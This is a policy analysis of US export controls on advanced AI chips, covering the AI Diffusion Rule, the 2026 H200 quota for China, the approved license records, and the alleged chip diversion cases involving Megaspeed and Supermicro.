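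Even an up-to-date dashboard would have missed some of the chips in a country. BIS described the allowance as a limit on the "installed base", which normally means the chips in place, but it planned to count licenses. Chips that arrived before 2025 did not count, so a country that already had 100,000 H100s would have started from zero. Small orders would not have appeared in the total because they needed no license, and chips for vetted companies counted only against those companies' own allowances. The dashboard could have shown a country at half its limit while vetted companies there owned several times the national allowance.

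BIS would have known much more about the vetted companies, which had to report twice a year how many chips of each type they had at each facility, including chips not yet installed. National validated end users also had to list their current customers, and BIS could review any vetted company's records on site. Applicants for national status had to describe how they could verify that chips had not left the authorized country. The rule suggested doing this by measuring how long a signal takes to travel between the chips and nearby secure servers, an early official reference to location verification.

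The rule could have helped a diverter by no longer counting chips toward an allowance after "loss, damage, failure, relocation, and resale". This makes sense for broken chips, which no longer provide computing power. But a vetted company at its limit of 40,000 H100s could have resold 2,000 and imported 2,000 more, even if the resold chips later ended up in China.

The rule included some protection against this. Vetted companies had to include losses and resales in their reports, and needed BIS's permission to transfer chips to anyone in an embargoed country. Theft or loss during shipping had to be reported to BIS within 30 days. The rule did not create a similar inventory report for buyers under ordinary licenses, although lost and resold chips were also supposed to be subtracted from the country total.

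### Visibility and leverage

BIS argued that a worldwide license requirement would let it see where advanced chips were going, who would own them and how they would be used. It cited public reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries in countries where exporters needed no license. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips after the United States tightened its controls on China. License applications would at least have given officials the buyer's name and the number of chips before they were shipped.

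Officials would still have had to check whether the named buyer was genuine. BIS estimated that the rule would add only about 800 submissions to its workload. The additional applications would have given its inspectors better records for choosing which sites to visit, but would not have increased the number of visits they could make.

The second argument for the rule was that the US could use access to chips to make companies improve their security. To get the larger allowance, a company had to bring its data centers up to a US government standard for cloud services that hold highly sensitive data, and have an accredited outside assessor confirm this every year. It needed either guards patrolling 24 hours a day or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time, and its server areas could not have windows. It had to screen staff with unescorted access for past work with the governments,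 militaries or intelligence services of embargoed countries. It also had to show that it did not depend on advanced chips or certain networking equipment from Chinese companies.

The incentive for governments was a doubled chip allowance and the chance for local companies to obtain national validated status. One passage of the rule makes an arrangement between the two governments a condition of that status, but another only allows BIS to seek one. Either way, a government that fell out with Washington could put its companies' chip supply at risk.

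The best argument for a flat country allowance is that it pressures buyers to accept costly security rules. If BIS had set each allowance according to local need, buyers would have had little reason to accept the rules. But the pressure depends on a shortage, which would also affect lawful buyers with no interest in running a large data center.

### Objections to the rule

The clearest objection is that one allowance cannot suit very different economies. An allowance of 50,000 H100s is one chip for every 28,000 people in India, which has more than 1.4 billion people, and one for every 11 in Malta, which has a little over half a million. BIS would also have approved applications until the allowance ran out, so a single large order could have used up India's allowance and left later applicants with only the small-order exemption.

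Defenders of the rule could reply that vetted companies could have brought India more chips than its country allowance. Several could have operated there, each with up to 320,000 H100s by 2027. An American cloud provider with a million H100s worldwide could have placed 70,000 of them in India, more than its allowance. This argument holds for countries where large cloud companies want to build. The allowance would have mattered more elsewhere, and for local companies that could not afford the security requirements. India's access to computing power would also have depended heavily on American companies and on decisions in Washington.

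The small-order exemption had a different weakness. Ten unrelated buyers that each took 1,700 H100s a year for three years would receive

10 × 1,700 × 3 = 51,000 chips,

slightly more than the full country allowance, without a single license. Each buyer had to certify that it was within its yearly limit, and the seller had to send BIS a copy within 30 days of shipping. Sellers also had to notify BIS in advance of shipments of about 200 H100s or more. But BIS would have depended on the buyers' own statements, and a smuggler who set up ten companies with concealed ownership could sign ten certificates.

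The exemption spared BIS from reviewing every university and startup that wanted a few hundred chips. Because 1,700 H100s are less than 2% of the 120,000 that BIS apparently thought a leading cluster contained in early 2025, no single small buyer could train a frontier model. This addresses the worry about rival AI developers abroad well, but it does not address smuggling, because a smuggler can combine chips from many small orders after they arrive.

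American chip and cloud companies objected more broadly that countries unable to buy enough American chips would turn to Chinese suppliers, who would gain customers and revenue and might eventually set the technical standards. Buyers who built their software around Chinese chips would be hard to win back. The rule's security conditions also made it harder to buy from both countries, because a company could not obtain the large allowance while it depended on advanced Chinese chips.

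The risk that the limits would push buyers toward Chinese chips depended on how many chips Chinese manufacturers could spare for export. BIS had made it harder for them to expand in December 2024, when it tightened its controls on chipmaking equipment and on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. A buyer who reached the limit in 2025 could more easily have rented computing power from an American cloud provider than found 50,000 good Chinese chips. The risk is greater over a longer period, because a lasting American limit would give Chinese manufacturers more customers as they expanded. Nobody can measure the effect, because BIS dropped the rule before buyers had to respond to it.

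Companies also complained, with some justification, that the rule was complex. A seller had to work out the location and headquarters of the buyer and its parent, the TPP of the chips, the remaining country allowance and which of several exemptions applied. The law firm Perkins Coie wrote in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) that the rule contained "arguably the most complex export controls and license exceptions ever promulgated by BIS". Much of that complexity came from exceptions that softened the flat allowance, so a simpler rule with the same allowance would have been harsher on lawful buyers.

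### From non-enforcement to rescission

In May 2025 the Trump administration called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic," instructed enforcement officials not to apply it, and promised a simpler replacement. The old text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations until BIS completed a new rulemaking. That text still required a license to send an H100 to Poland, but BIS would not act against a seller who shipped without one.

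Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether the announcement was itself a rule. The Commerce Department argued that it had only begun to rescind the Diffusion Rule and told the public how it would use its discretion. GAO partly disagreed in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (May 12, 2026). It found that the planned rescission was not yet final, but that the blanket decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule was itself a rule. The department therefore should have submitted that decision to Congress, which could have voted to reject it.

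On February 26, 2026, BIS had sent the White House a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" for review, but it withdrew the rule in mid-March, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported. An earlier official summary had described the project as rescinding parts of the Diffusion Rule and creating a "more streamlined framework" for exporting American AI technology.

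The rule formally ended on November 19, 2026, eighteen months after BIS stopped enforcing it. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the replacement restored the earlier license requirements for particular groups of countries. BIS no longer set a chip allowance for each country.

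## H200 chips for China in 2026: a quota tied to American sales

In January 2026 BIS introduced a quota that let Nvidia sell China up to half as many H200s as it had shipped to American customers. This limit rises with sales in the United States, whereas the Diffusion Rule would have given each middle-group country a fixed amount of computing power.

The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 but more and faster memory. In December 2025, President Trump allowed its sale to China, along with similar chips from AMD and Intel, with a 25% fee for the US government, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Trump's green light for Nvidia chip sales to China* (2025).

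### Which sales qualify

Under the rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the next month, a chip must have a TPP under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth, the rate at which it exchanges data with its memory, under 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is well below both limits, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800. AMD's MI325X is much closer to them, at about 20,900 and 6,000. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips are too fast. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, so a company cannot design a new model for China that falls just below the limits.

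BIS reviews applications for these chips case by case, instead of presuming denial, only when the chips are exported from the United States to a user in China or Macau. It still presumes denial if the chips would go to China from another country, if a buyer in China wants to transfer them to someone else there, or if the user is the foreign branch of a Chinese company. The restriction on transfers within China is the most relevant to diversion. A Chinese company with spare H200s needs permission from BIS to sell them to another company in China, and BIS would probably refuse.

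### The 50% cap

BIS's introduction to the rule describes the cap in terms of products shipped. The regulation itself counts TPP and applies this test to each model:

TPP exported to China and Macau ≤ 50% × TPP shipped to customers for use in the United States.

Every H200 has the same TPP, so counting chips gives the same result as adding up their TPP. The American total covers sales from the day the model went on sale to the date of the license application. Nvidia had been selling H200s in the United States since 2024, so it had a large allowance from the beginning. American sales of other models, such as Blackwell chips, do not add to the H200 allowance.

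Suppose a company has shipped 1,000,000 chips of one model to American customers, and lawful buyers in China need 200,000. The table shows what happens if either number changes.

| Situation | Shipped in the US | Cap for China | Lawful need in China | Cap minus need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 200,000 | 300,000 |
| American sales grow | 1,600,000 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 600,000 |
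| Chinese need grows | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 700,000 | −200,000 |

At the starting point, smugglers could divert 300,000 chips without total shipments exceeding the cap. When American sales grow, that number doubles, even though nothing has changed in China. In the last row, Chinese need has grown, but American customers have switched to a newer model, so the cap has stopped rising and lawful buyers are 200,000 chips short. The American total also never falls, because it includes chips that their owners have since scrapped.

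BIS wrote that the conditions should keep the destination country's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. A cap tied to American sales serves that purpose because Chinese companies can lawfully import at most half as many H200s as American customers have bought, and the Americans can also buy faster chips. BIS did not design the cap to match Chinese need. The rule does not require officials to estimate how many chips Chinese companies can use for lawful purposes, so they have no figure to compare with the shipments.

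The cap is at least easy to check. BIS gets the American total from the seller, whose sales accounts should match it.

### Supply, testing and users

Some of the other conditions protect American customers. The promise not to delay American orders covers the seller's other advanced chips as well as the model it wants to export. The applicant must also show that production for China will not take factory capacity away from similar or better chips for Americans. This is fairly easy to show for H200s already in its warehouse, but harder for new production, because the factory might otherwise have used the same equipment to make something else.

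The laboratory that tests the chips chooses its own sample and must have no financial stake in the companies involved. Its test would catch a seller who shipped Blackwell chips labeled as H200s. But the test takes place before the chips leave the country, so it cannot help officials find out where they end up.

The conditions on users come closest to addressing diversion. Applicants must confirm that the chips are not for military or weapons use and that no party to the sale is on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organizations that need a license to receive American goods. The buyer's KYC checks must prevent military users and listed organizations from using the chips remotely. If the buyer rents out computing power, the applicant must verify that the buyer will not transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone not named in the license application, unless BIS agrees.

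BIS depends on the seller and the buyer for most of this information. A Chinese cloud company decides which customers to report, and an official in Washington cannot easily tell if the list is incomplete. BIS wrote that it would "routinely confirm" relevant parts of the certifications, but it had fewer people to do so. Tom's Hardware's *US export control agency has lost nearly a fifth*, summarizing Bloomberg's reporting, says BIS lost 101 employees, or 19% of its staff. It also says that some approvals were taking months and that BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, insisted on personally examining nearly every application.

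### The 25% tariff

Factories in Taiwan assemble the H200, but BIS's case-by-case policy covers only exports from the United States, so chips for China have to travel through the United States first. On January 14, 2026, the day before the BIS rule took effect, Trump issued a proclamation imposing a 25% duty on imports of certain advanced chips. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) notes that the proclamation's performance limits are similar but not identical to those in the rule. The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026) reports that the duty is aimed at chips that pass through the United States on their way to other countries.

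The duty gives the government the 25% that Trump had announced. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports but allows them on imports, and routing the chips through the United States makes them taxable as imports. It also lets customs officers count every lawful H200 bound for China, which they could not do if the chips went there directly from Taiwan. But the duty on a $30,000 chip would be $7,500, and if the buyer pays it, smuggled chips and rented computing power become more attractive.

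### What companies requested and what BIS approved

Export license applications are normally confidential, but US law lets Congress publish them if keeping them secret would be against the national interest. On November 19, 2026, House Foreign Affairs Committee Chairman Brian Mast used that power to release records of AI chip licenses for China, covering December 2025 to May 11, 2026 (*Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority*, 2026).

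In that period companies asked to sell 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, and BIS approved 879,868. *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*, by Eastland and Ford, compares requests with approvals for four of the best-known buyers.

| Buyer | Business | Requested | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Social media and games | 150,000 | 150,000 |
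| Alibaba | Online retail and cloud services | about 950,000 | 75,000 |
| Baidu | Internet search | 43,000 | 43,000 |
| BYD | Cars | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| All Chinese buyers | | 3.4 million | 879,868 |

The approved total is more than 17 times the 50,000 H100s that a country like Poland would have received over three years as its basic allowance under the Diffusion Rule. It is about a quarter of what companies requested, or about a third if Alibaba's very large request is left out. BIS did not necessarily refuse the rest, because some applications may still have been awaiting a decision in May.

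EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists seven approvals for 75,000 chips each. BIS approved that number of Nvidia chips each for Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the parent company of TikTok. It approved the same number of AMD chips each for subsidiaries of Tencent and ByteDance, for the ride-hailing company DiDi and for the video app Kuaishou. The identical amounts suggest that BIS was limiting each customer to 75,000 chips from each supplier, although the January rule doesn't include this limit. A limit like this would be a second quota unrelated to need, since a ride-hailing company could buy as many AMD chips as one of China's largest internet companies.

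All four companies in the table are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. Together they received approval for 272,000 chips, or 31% of the total. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called this "astonishing" and questioned whether the Commerce Department had done a serious national security review.

The criticism is weaker for three of the companies because of the timing. Tencent had been on the list since January 2025, but the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD only in June 2026, after BIS had approved their licenses. Commerce officials did have some warning, because the Pentagon had added the three companies in February and then withdrawn that version of the list.

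The Pentagon's list is separate from the Entity List, and the January rule does not mention it. BIS could therefore approve chip sales to Tencent without breaking its own rule, as long as it judged that Tencent was not a military user. BIS evidently disagreed with the Pentagon about the company, and no reason appears in the licenses or the public statements about them.

### "Low" risk on every application

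According to the committee, Nvidia and AMD described the risk of diversion as "low" in every application. Sellers have an obvious interest in giving that rating, and because it is the same for every application, inspectors cannot use it to choose which buyers to investigate.

A closer look at Nvidia's applications might have raised concerns about two installers they named, Beijing New Matrix and Maginfra, which were to build the chips into servers for other companies' data centers. New York Times reporters visited their offices and found them empty, and people nearby had not heard of either company. The investigation, summarized in Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*, linked New Matrix's main owners to a Chinese private equity firm under US sanctions, and Maginfra to Inspur, a server maker that the United States blacklisted in 2023 for supporting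 the Chinese military.

The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, called both "fake companies" and said he suspected them of being fronts for smuggling. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that neither replied to CNBC's requests for comment. Nobody has shown that either company diverted a chip. Accounts differ on whether BIS approved the applications that named them. Tom's Hardware reports that it did, while Mast discussed what it would mean "if" BIS had approved them.

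An installer has physical control of the chips before they reach the data center, so it could easily divert some. But the rule's requirements on physical security and customer checks apply to the final recipient. The January conditions require little of an installer beyond not being on the Entity List or another list of restricted parties. A pre-license check on the installers could have found the empty offices.

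The records also include Nvidia's April 6, 2026, application to sell 40,800 H200s to New Century Lettall Data Service. Dhar reports in *Nvidia asked to sell chips to companies tied to Chinese military* that the company belongs to a network tied to Megaspeed, which US authorities are investigating over suspected chip smuggling. One of New Century's past owners was an investment firm controlled by a relative of Megaspeed's former chief executive. RedState, a conservative news site, adds in *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026) that New Century's current owner also has a majority stake in a maker of parts for Chinese radar and missiles. That claim comes from the New York Times and the research firm Strider.

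Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its internal no-sell list in June 2025, ten months before it described the risk of this sale as low. A list of names would not have stopped the sale, because the buyer had a different name. Finding the connection required searching ownership records in China. The available accounts do not report that BIS approved the application, and Nvidia says it "did not and will not" ship an H200 to the company.

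### How many chips arrived

A Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China by late February (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). On May 11, the government's tables still listed the approved sales as "Approved, not shipped". In July, Kessler told the House committee that shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India. Nair's *US Approves H200 Chip Sales to Chinese Firms* quotes him as calling them "trivial".

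Deliveries then grew. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in revenue from H200 sales to China for the three months that ended in October, about 2.2% of its data-center revenue. In the previous quarter the share was under 1%. Nvidia did not report the number of chips, but an assumed price of $25,000 to $30,000 each gives

$2.4 billion ÷ $30,000 = 80,000 chips

$2.4 billion ÷ $25,000 = 96,000 chips.

That is roughly a tenth of the 879,868 chips that BIS had approved by May. The true share could be lower if BIS has approved more since then, or somewhat higher once the earlier deliveries are included. AMD has not disclosed how many of its approved chips it shipped.

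In November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had stopped all H200 shipments to China, including licensed ones. Nvidia did not give a reason.

### The argument over the sales

The administration's main argument is about competition between chipmakers. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, argued that access to American chips discourages Huawei and other Chinese companies from redoubling their efforts to catch up with Nvidia and AMD. In a January press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security, Kessler predicted that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

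BusinessWorld's *Trump's greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers* reports that Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, called the idea that sales would hold Huawei back a "fantasy". Stewart Baker, a former Homeland Security official, expects China to build its own chip industry whatever the United States sells. The disagreement depends on whether H200s replace Chinese chips or add to China's total supply. If Chinese companies already buy every chip Huawei can make, each H200 gives China more computing power without taking a sale from Huawei.

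Critics also object to how officials handled the applications. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, said BIS appeared to approve sales "with little scrutiny". Liza Tobin, a former China director at the National Security Council, doubted that either the Commerce Department or Nvidia was doing enough to ensure that buyers followed the license terms.

The Commerce Department replied that several agencies take part in each decision. Nvidia said that the review had lasted more than half a year and that its shipments were legal, limited in volume and subject to strict conditions. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, said the approvals did not look indiscriminate, since BIS had approved only about one chip in four.

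Rasgon is right that BIS did not accept everything, but the share of chips approved is weak evidence of careful vetting. A ceiling of 75,000 chips per customer would have cut Alibaba's request by 92% even if nobody had looked into Alibaba. The empty offices and the New Century Lettall application are better evidence, and they suggest that at least Nvidia, which submitted those names, did not vet them carefully.

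### Beijing's limits

China's government restricted the sales more tightly than the American cap did. In December 2025, officials from China's economic planning and industry ministries met Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent and asked what they would use the H200s for and how many they wanted, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. The officials considered limiting imports and requiring companies to buy Chinese chips as well. As of late December, Beijing had approved no purchases (SiliconANGLE (2025)). It began allowing them only around the middle of 2026 and approved few.

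The answers to these questions resemble the estimates that importing countries send to the International Narcotics Control Board. But Beijing was trying to protect its own chipmakers and had no duty to share the answers with Washington, so Chinese officials may have had a better estimate of demand than the American officials licensing the exports.

Linking imports to purchases of Chinese chips also weakens Sacks's argument. If a company can buy H200s only when it also buys Huawei chips, American sales may do little to reduce Huawei's orders. Sales might still slow Huawei if Beijing relaxed that policy, but its caution in 2026 suggests it saw this risk to its own industry and acted to prevent it.

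## Megaspeed and Supermicro: alleged diversion through Southeast Asia

The 2026 quota on H200s does not count chips declared for Malaysia or Thailand and later moved to China. Until November 2026, companies in much of Southeast Asia could buy Nvidia's best chips without a US license, so no American official had to approve the buyer first.

US authorities suspect that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, diverted chips to China. Megaspeed denies it, and US prosecutors have announced no charges against it. In a separate case, prosecutors allege that a co-founder of Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a California company that builds servers around Nvidia chips, helped send servers to China through a Southeast Asian buyer. He denies the charges. A contractor in the same case has pleaded guilty.

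### How Megaspeed grew

Megaspeed rents out computing power from data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia. It began as the Singapore branch of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company. Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), which summarizes a Bloomberg investigation, reports that 7Road sold the branch in 2023 to a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Huang Le, also known as Alice Huang. That November, her company sold it to a Singapore shell company whose owner, Tan Yong Pong, is now Megaspeed's chief executive. Four days later, Nvidia made Megaspeed an official cloud partner.

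By November 2025 Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, according to Malaysian and Indonesian customs data, and had become Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. More than half of the chips were Blackwells, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China.

Several warning signs were visible before most of these chips shipped:

- Megaspeed had $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023. The hardware it went on to import cost about 800 times as much.
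- It had three owners in 2023, the first of them a Chinese gaming company.
- It bought many of its servers from Aivres, a California company partly owned by the blacklisted Chinese server maker Inspur.
- As orders accumulated, they outgrew the data center capacity that Megaspeed had declared, a mismatch that Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls* describes.

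*Alice Huang's Ties With Gaming Tycoons And Crime Syndicates*, NDTV's summary of a Financial Times investigation, reports that server makers buying from Nvidia had to show that their new customers had three years of corporate records and no Chinese majority owner. Neither requirement covers how many chips a customer can house.

The money may have a lawful explanation. Reuters has seen internal records of 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, which The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) values at about $13.3 billion. Much of the business involved Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. Head Topics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts* describes one refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems. If Alibaba paid in advance for computing power, Megaspeed did not need much cash of its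 own. Renting chips in Malaysia to a Chinese company was generally legal at the time.

The $13.3 billion is the sum of contracts, deposits, loans and linked transactions, so it may count the same servers more than once and does not measure hardware delivered. The records do not show any hardware reaching China.

### Comparing imports with the chips on site

With import records and a count at the data centers, an investigator can do a simple piece of stock accounting:

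unexplained chips = imports − lawful departures − chips found on site.

Lawful departures are chips that the company has resold with any necessary permission, returned to a supplier or scrapped. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes the other two numbers from Bloomberg. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 processors, and Nvidia had catalogued Megaspeed-owned servers and racks at its sites equivalent to about 86,000. No figure for lawful departures is public. If there were none, the result is

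136,000 − 0 − 86,000 = 50,000,

or 37% of the imports. Most of the apparently missing chips are Blackwells, so Epoch AI values them at about 111,000 H100e.

The import figure looks roughly right. Dividing $4.6 billion by 136,000 gives about $34,000 per chip, a plausible price for chips already built into servers. But several things other than diversion could account for part of the gap:

- The import total runs to November 2025. Chips that arrived after Nvidia's staff visited, or that were still in a warehouse, would be missing from the count.
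- The total combines the customs records of two countries, so a server that Megaspeed moved from Malaysia to Indonesia could appear twice.
- Nvidia catalogued servers and racks that Megaspeed owned. If Megaspeed had imported some on behalf of customers, they might not be on the list.

If 15,000 chips arrived after the visits, 8,000 appear twice in the customs data, and Megaspeed returned 2,000 faulty ones, the unexplained number would fall to 25,000. Other errors would increase it. The 136,000 figure is a minimum and excludes anything Megaspeed imported into Thailand, where it also has a subsidiary.

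The dates of the imports are also uncertain. Bloomberg's $4.6 billion figure covers 2023 through November 2025, while the Financial Times attributes the same sum to one Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, between December 2024 and December 2025. The two figures may cover much the same shipments. If so, most of the chips arrived late in Bloomberg's period, which makes the timing explanation more plausible.

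Nvidia says it inspected Megaspeed's data centers several times and found all the chips there. That is hard to reconcile with the gap of 50,000 chips unless Nvidia used a different list of purchases, perhaps one that left out some servers sold by other companies. Bloomberg found no clear evidence that chips had gone to China, but the Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that many had. Indonesian police who raided a Megaspeed subsidiary in 2026 reportedly found rows of empty racks, which would be consistent with either diversion or a lawful move to another site. Epoch AI considers it possible that none of the 50,000 chips reached China.

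On November 12, 2026, Megaspeed said it had hired an American law firm to count its chips and review its compliance with export rules, but it did not say how many chips it owns. An inventory would be most useful if it listed serial numbers, which investigators could match against the server makers' shipping records. A total alone might include chips that Megaspeed had borrowed or bought elsewhere.

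### How the Megaspeed investigation stands

The U.S. Commerce Department noticed Megaspeed well before the press did. According to the *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), the department opened an investigation in 2024 after detecting suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for sales records. In June Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and BIS agents visited the company with Singaporean police and interviewed Alice Huang, whom the statement calls its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The statement does not report what the agents found.

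Accounts differ on who was running Megaspeed at the time. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist* reports that Alice Huang was the company's managing director only from March to November 2023. Megaspeed says she left in August 2025. In February 2026, Singapore barred her from returning for giving investigators inaccurate information about her role.

BIS did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List until November 23, 2026, 17 months after the visit. It also listed six related companies, including Speedmatrix and Alibaba's Apex. Alibaba says Apex never diverted chips. By the time Megaspeed was listed, the case had become a political scandal. Jensen Huang had briefly resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over a relationship with Alice Huang, whom US officials suspect of spying for China. Beijing calls the suspicion groundless.

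BIS will presumably refuse any license to ship American goods to these companies. The Star's *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist* quotes BIS as citing a "significant risk" of the companies "being or becoming involved" in diversion, which is not a finding that diversion took place.

Lawyers may still argue about the listing's reach. Chris McGuire pointed out that it lacks the usual footnote extending it to foreign-made goods that contain American technology, and factories in Asia make most AI chips. In Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*, a BIS spokesperson rejects that reading and says exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is now unlawful, wherever the chip was made.

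Malaysia's trade ministry and customs are checking whether Speedmatrix re-exported any chips and, if so, whether it did so lawfully. The Korea Times' *Malaysia probes Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* (2026) reports that Speedmatrix needed no permit to bring chips in, but that since July 2025 Malaysia has required one to send high-performance American AI chips out of or through the country. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said there was no evidence that the hardware had left, but his trade ministry stressed that it had never cleared the company.

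### The Supermicro indictment

The other case involves servers from Supermicro, which accounts for about 9% of Nvidia's revenue. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three men: Wally Liaw, a Supermicro co-founder and board member; Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, an outside contractor. The company is not a defendant.

The indictment alleges that Liaw and Chang had executives at a Southeast Asian company, which it calls "Company-1", order servers as if for the company's own use, and that the servers then went to China. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* says the defendants and the buyer prepared false records naming Company-1 as the end user. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that Company-1 was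 based in Thailand and that the servers reached Alibaba, which denies receiving them.

Press accounts often describe this as $2.5 billion of smuggled chips, but the indictment contains three different amounts:

| Alleged amount | What prosecutors say about it |
|---|---|
| About $2.5 billion | Company-1 bought servers worth this much from Supermicro in 2024 and 2025 |
| "Most" of the servers it ordered | The scheme diverted them to China |
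| At least $510 million | The scheme diverted this much between late April and mid-May 2025 |

If "most" refers to value, it means more than $1.25 billion. Epoch AI accordingly uses a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion.

When the AI Diffusion Rule came out in January 2025, Liaw allegedly told an executive at Company-1 that they needed to speed up deliveries before its license requirement took effect in May. Servers worth $510 million, about a fifth of the total by value, then went to China within a few weeks, according to Business Standard's *US charges Super Micro co-founder with smuggling AI chips to China*. BIS had given companies those months to prepare for the rule, and if prosecutors are right, the defendants used them to ship more servers.

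Prosecutors also allege that Company-1 did not have the capacity to store or use the quantities it was buying. Some arithmetic shows how large a mismatch this could be. Epoch AI estimates that $2.5 billion would buy about 80,000 chips, roughly half of them Blackwell B200s. At eight chips to a server, that is 10,000 servers. A server with eight H100s can draw about 10 kilowatts, and one with eight B200s about 14, so running them all would take up to

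5,000 × 10 kW + 5,000 × 14 kW = 120,000 kW,

or 120 megawatts, before cooling. That is roughly the average electricity use of 100,000 American homes. A supplier that asked for the buyer's power contract could have found out whether it had anything close to this.

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice, and the court plans to sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is free on a $5 million bond; the court had set his trial for November 2, 2026. Chang remains a fugitive. Supermicro has cut ties with all three men. UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case* reports that an independent review, which the company announced in August, concluded that Supermicro's current senior management had not known of the alleged scheme.

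### What the inspections found

Inspectors visited Company-1's storage sites at least twice, and prosecutors say the defendants prepared for both visits. Supermicro's own compliance team carried out an audit in August 2025. By then the real servers had gone to China, and the defendants had allegedly set out thousands of non-working replicas in their place. *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia AI* (Scannell, 2026) reports the allegation that one auditor was elsewhere, enjoying entertainment at Company-1's expense, while Sun sent photographs and videos of the display.

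The Commerce Department inspected in December 2025. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* describes the charge that Sun helped stage replicas for that visit too and made false statements to the officer. Whether the officer believed them is unclear from the public account. Surveillance cameras had recorded the preparations, which later gave prosecutors strong evidence. According to Epoch AI, BIS also held Supermicro's shipments to Company-1 before the indictment, so someone at the agency was suspicious.

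These allegations matter for the stock accounting in the Megaspeed case because that method depends on an accurate count. If an inspector had accepted replicas as real, every server that Company-1 bought would have appeared to be in its warehouse. The allegations also make the inspector general's figures for checks connected with Russia and Belarus harder to interpret, since some of the 544 "favorable" results could come from buyers who deceived the inspectors.

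An inspector can make deception much harder by asking the operator to switch on a random sample of machines and run a calculation, which a replica cannot do. But most of Company-1's servers were supposedly in storage, and a buyer can always claim that the data center is not ready. After a few months, that claim also becomes a warning sign.

### BIS's guidance on warning signs

On May 13, 2025, the day it announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, BIS published guidance on preventing the diversion of advanced chips. The guidance lists warning signs, or "red flags", that should lead an exporter to ask more questions before shipping. They include

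- a customer that had never received advanced chips before the first US restrictions in October 2022;
- a customer that will not identify the end user or give the location of its parent company's headquarters;
- a data center that cannot confirm that it has the power, cooling and space to run the chips.

BIS also advised exporters to check when a new customer was founded and who owns it. The guidance did not create a license requirement. It matters because an older rule bars exporters from ignoring signs of an illegal sale, and BIS can treat a company that ignores them as having known about the violation.

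Megaspeed, which took its present form in 2023, would have matched the first sign and probably the third. Company-1 would have matched the third if the indictment is right. But the guidance came late for both. Commerce had been investigating Megaspeed since the previous year, and servers from the largest known wave of the Supermicro scheme were allegedly on their way to China on the day BIS published the list.

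Its other weakness is that it relies on the seller. An honest compliance officer can use the list to stop a sale, and a company that values its reputation has some reason to let them. In the Supermicro case, however, prosecutors accuse a board member and a general manager of arranging the deception of their own compliance team. Nvidia is a step further from the buyer because it often sells to server makers, who then sell to the user. It told the Financial Times that it refuses a sale if a server maker identifies Megaspeed as the customer, but this works only if the server maker gives the right name.

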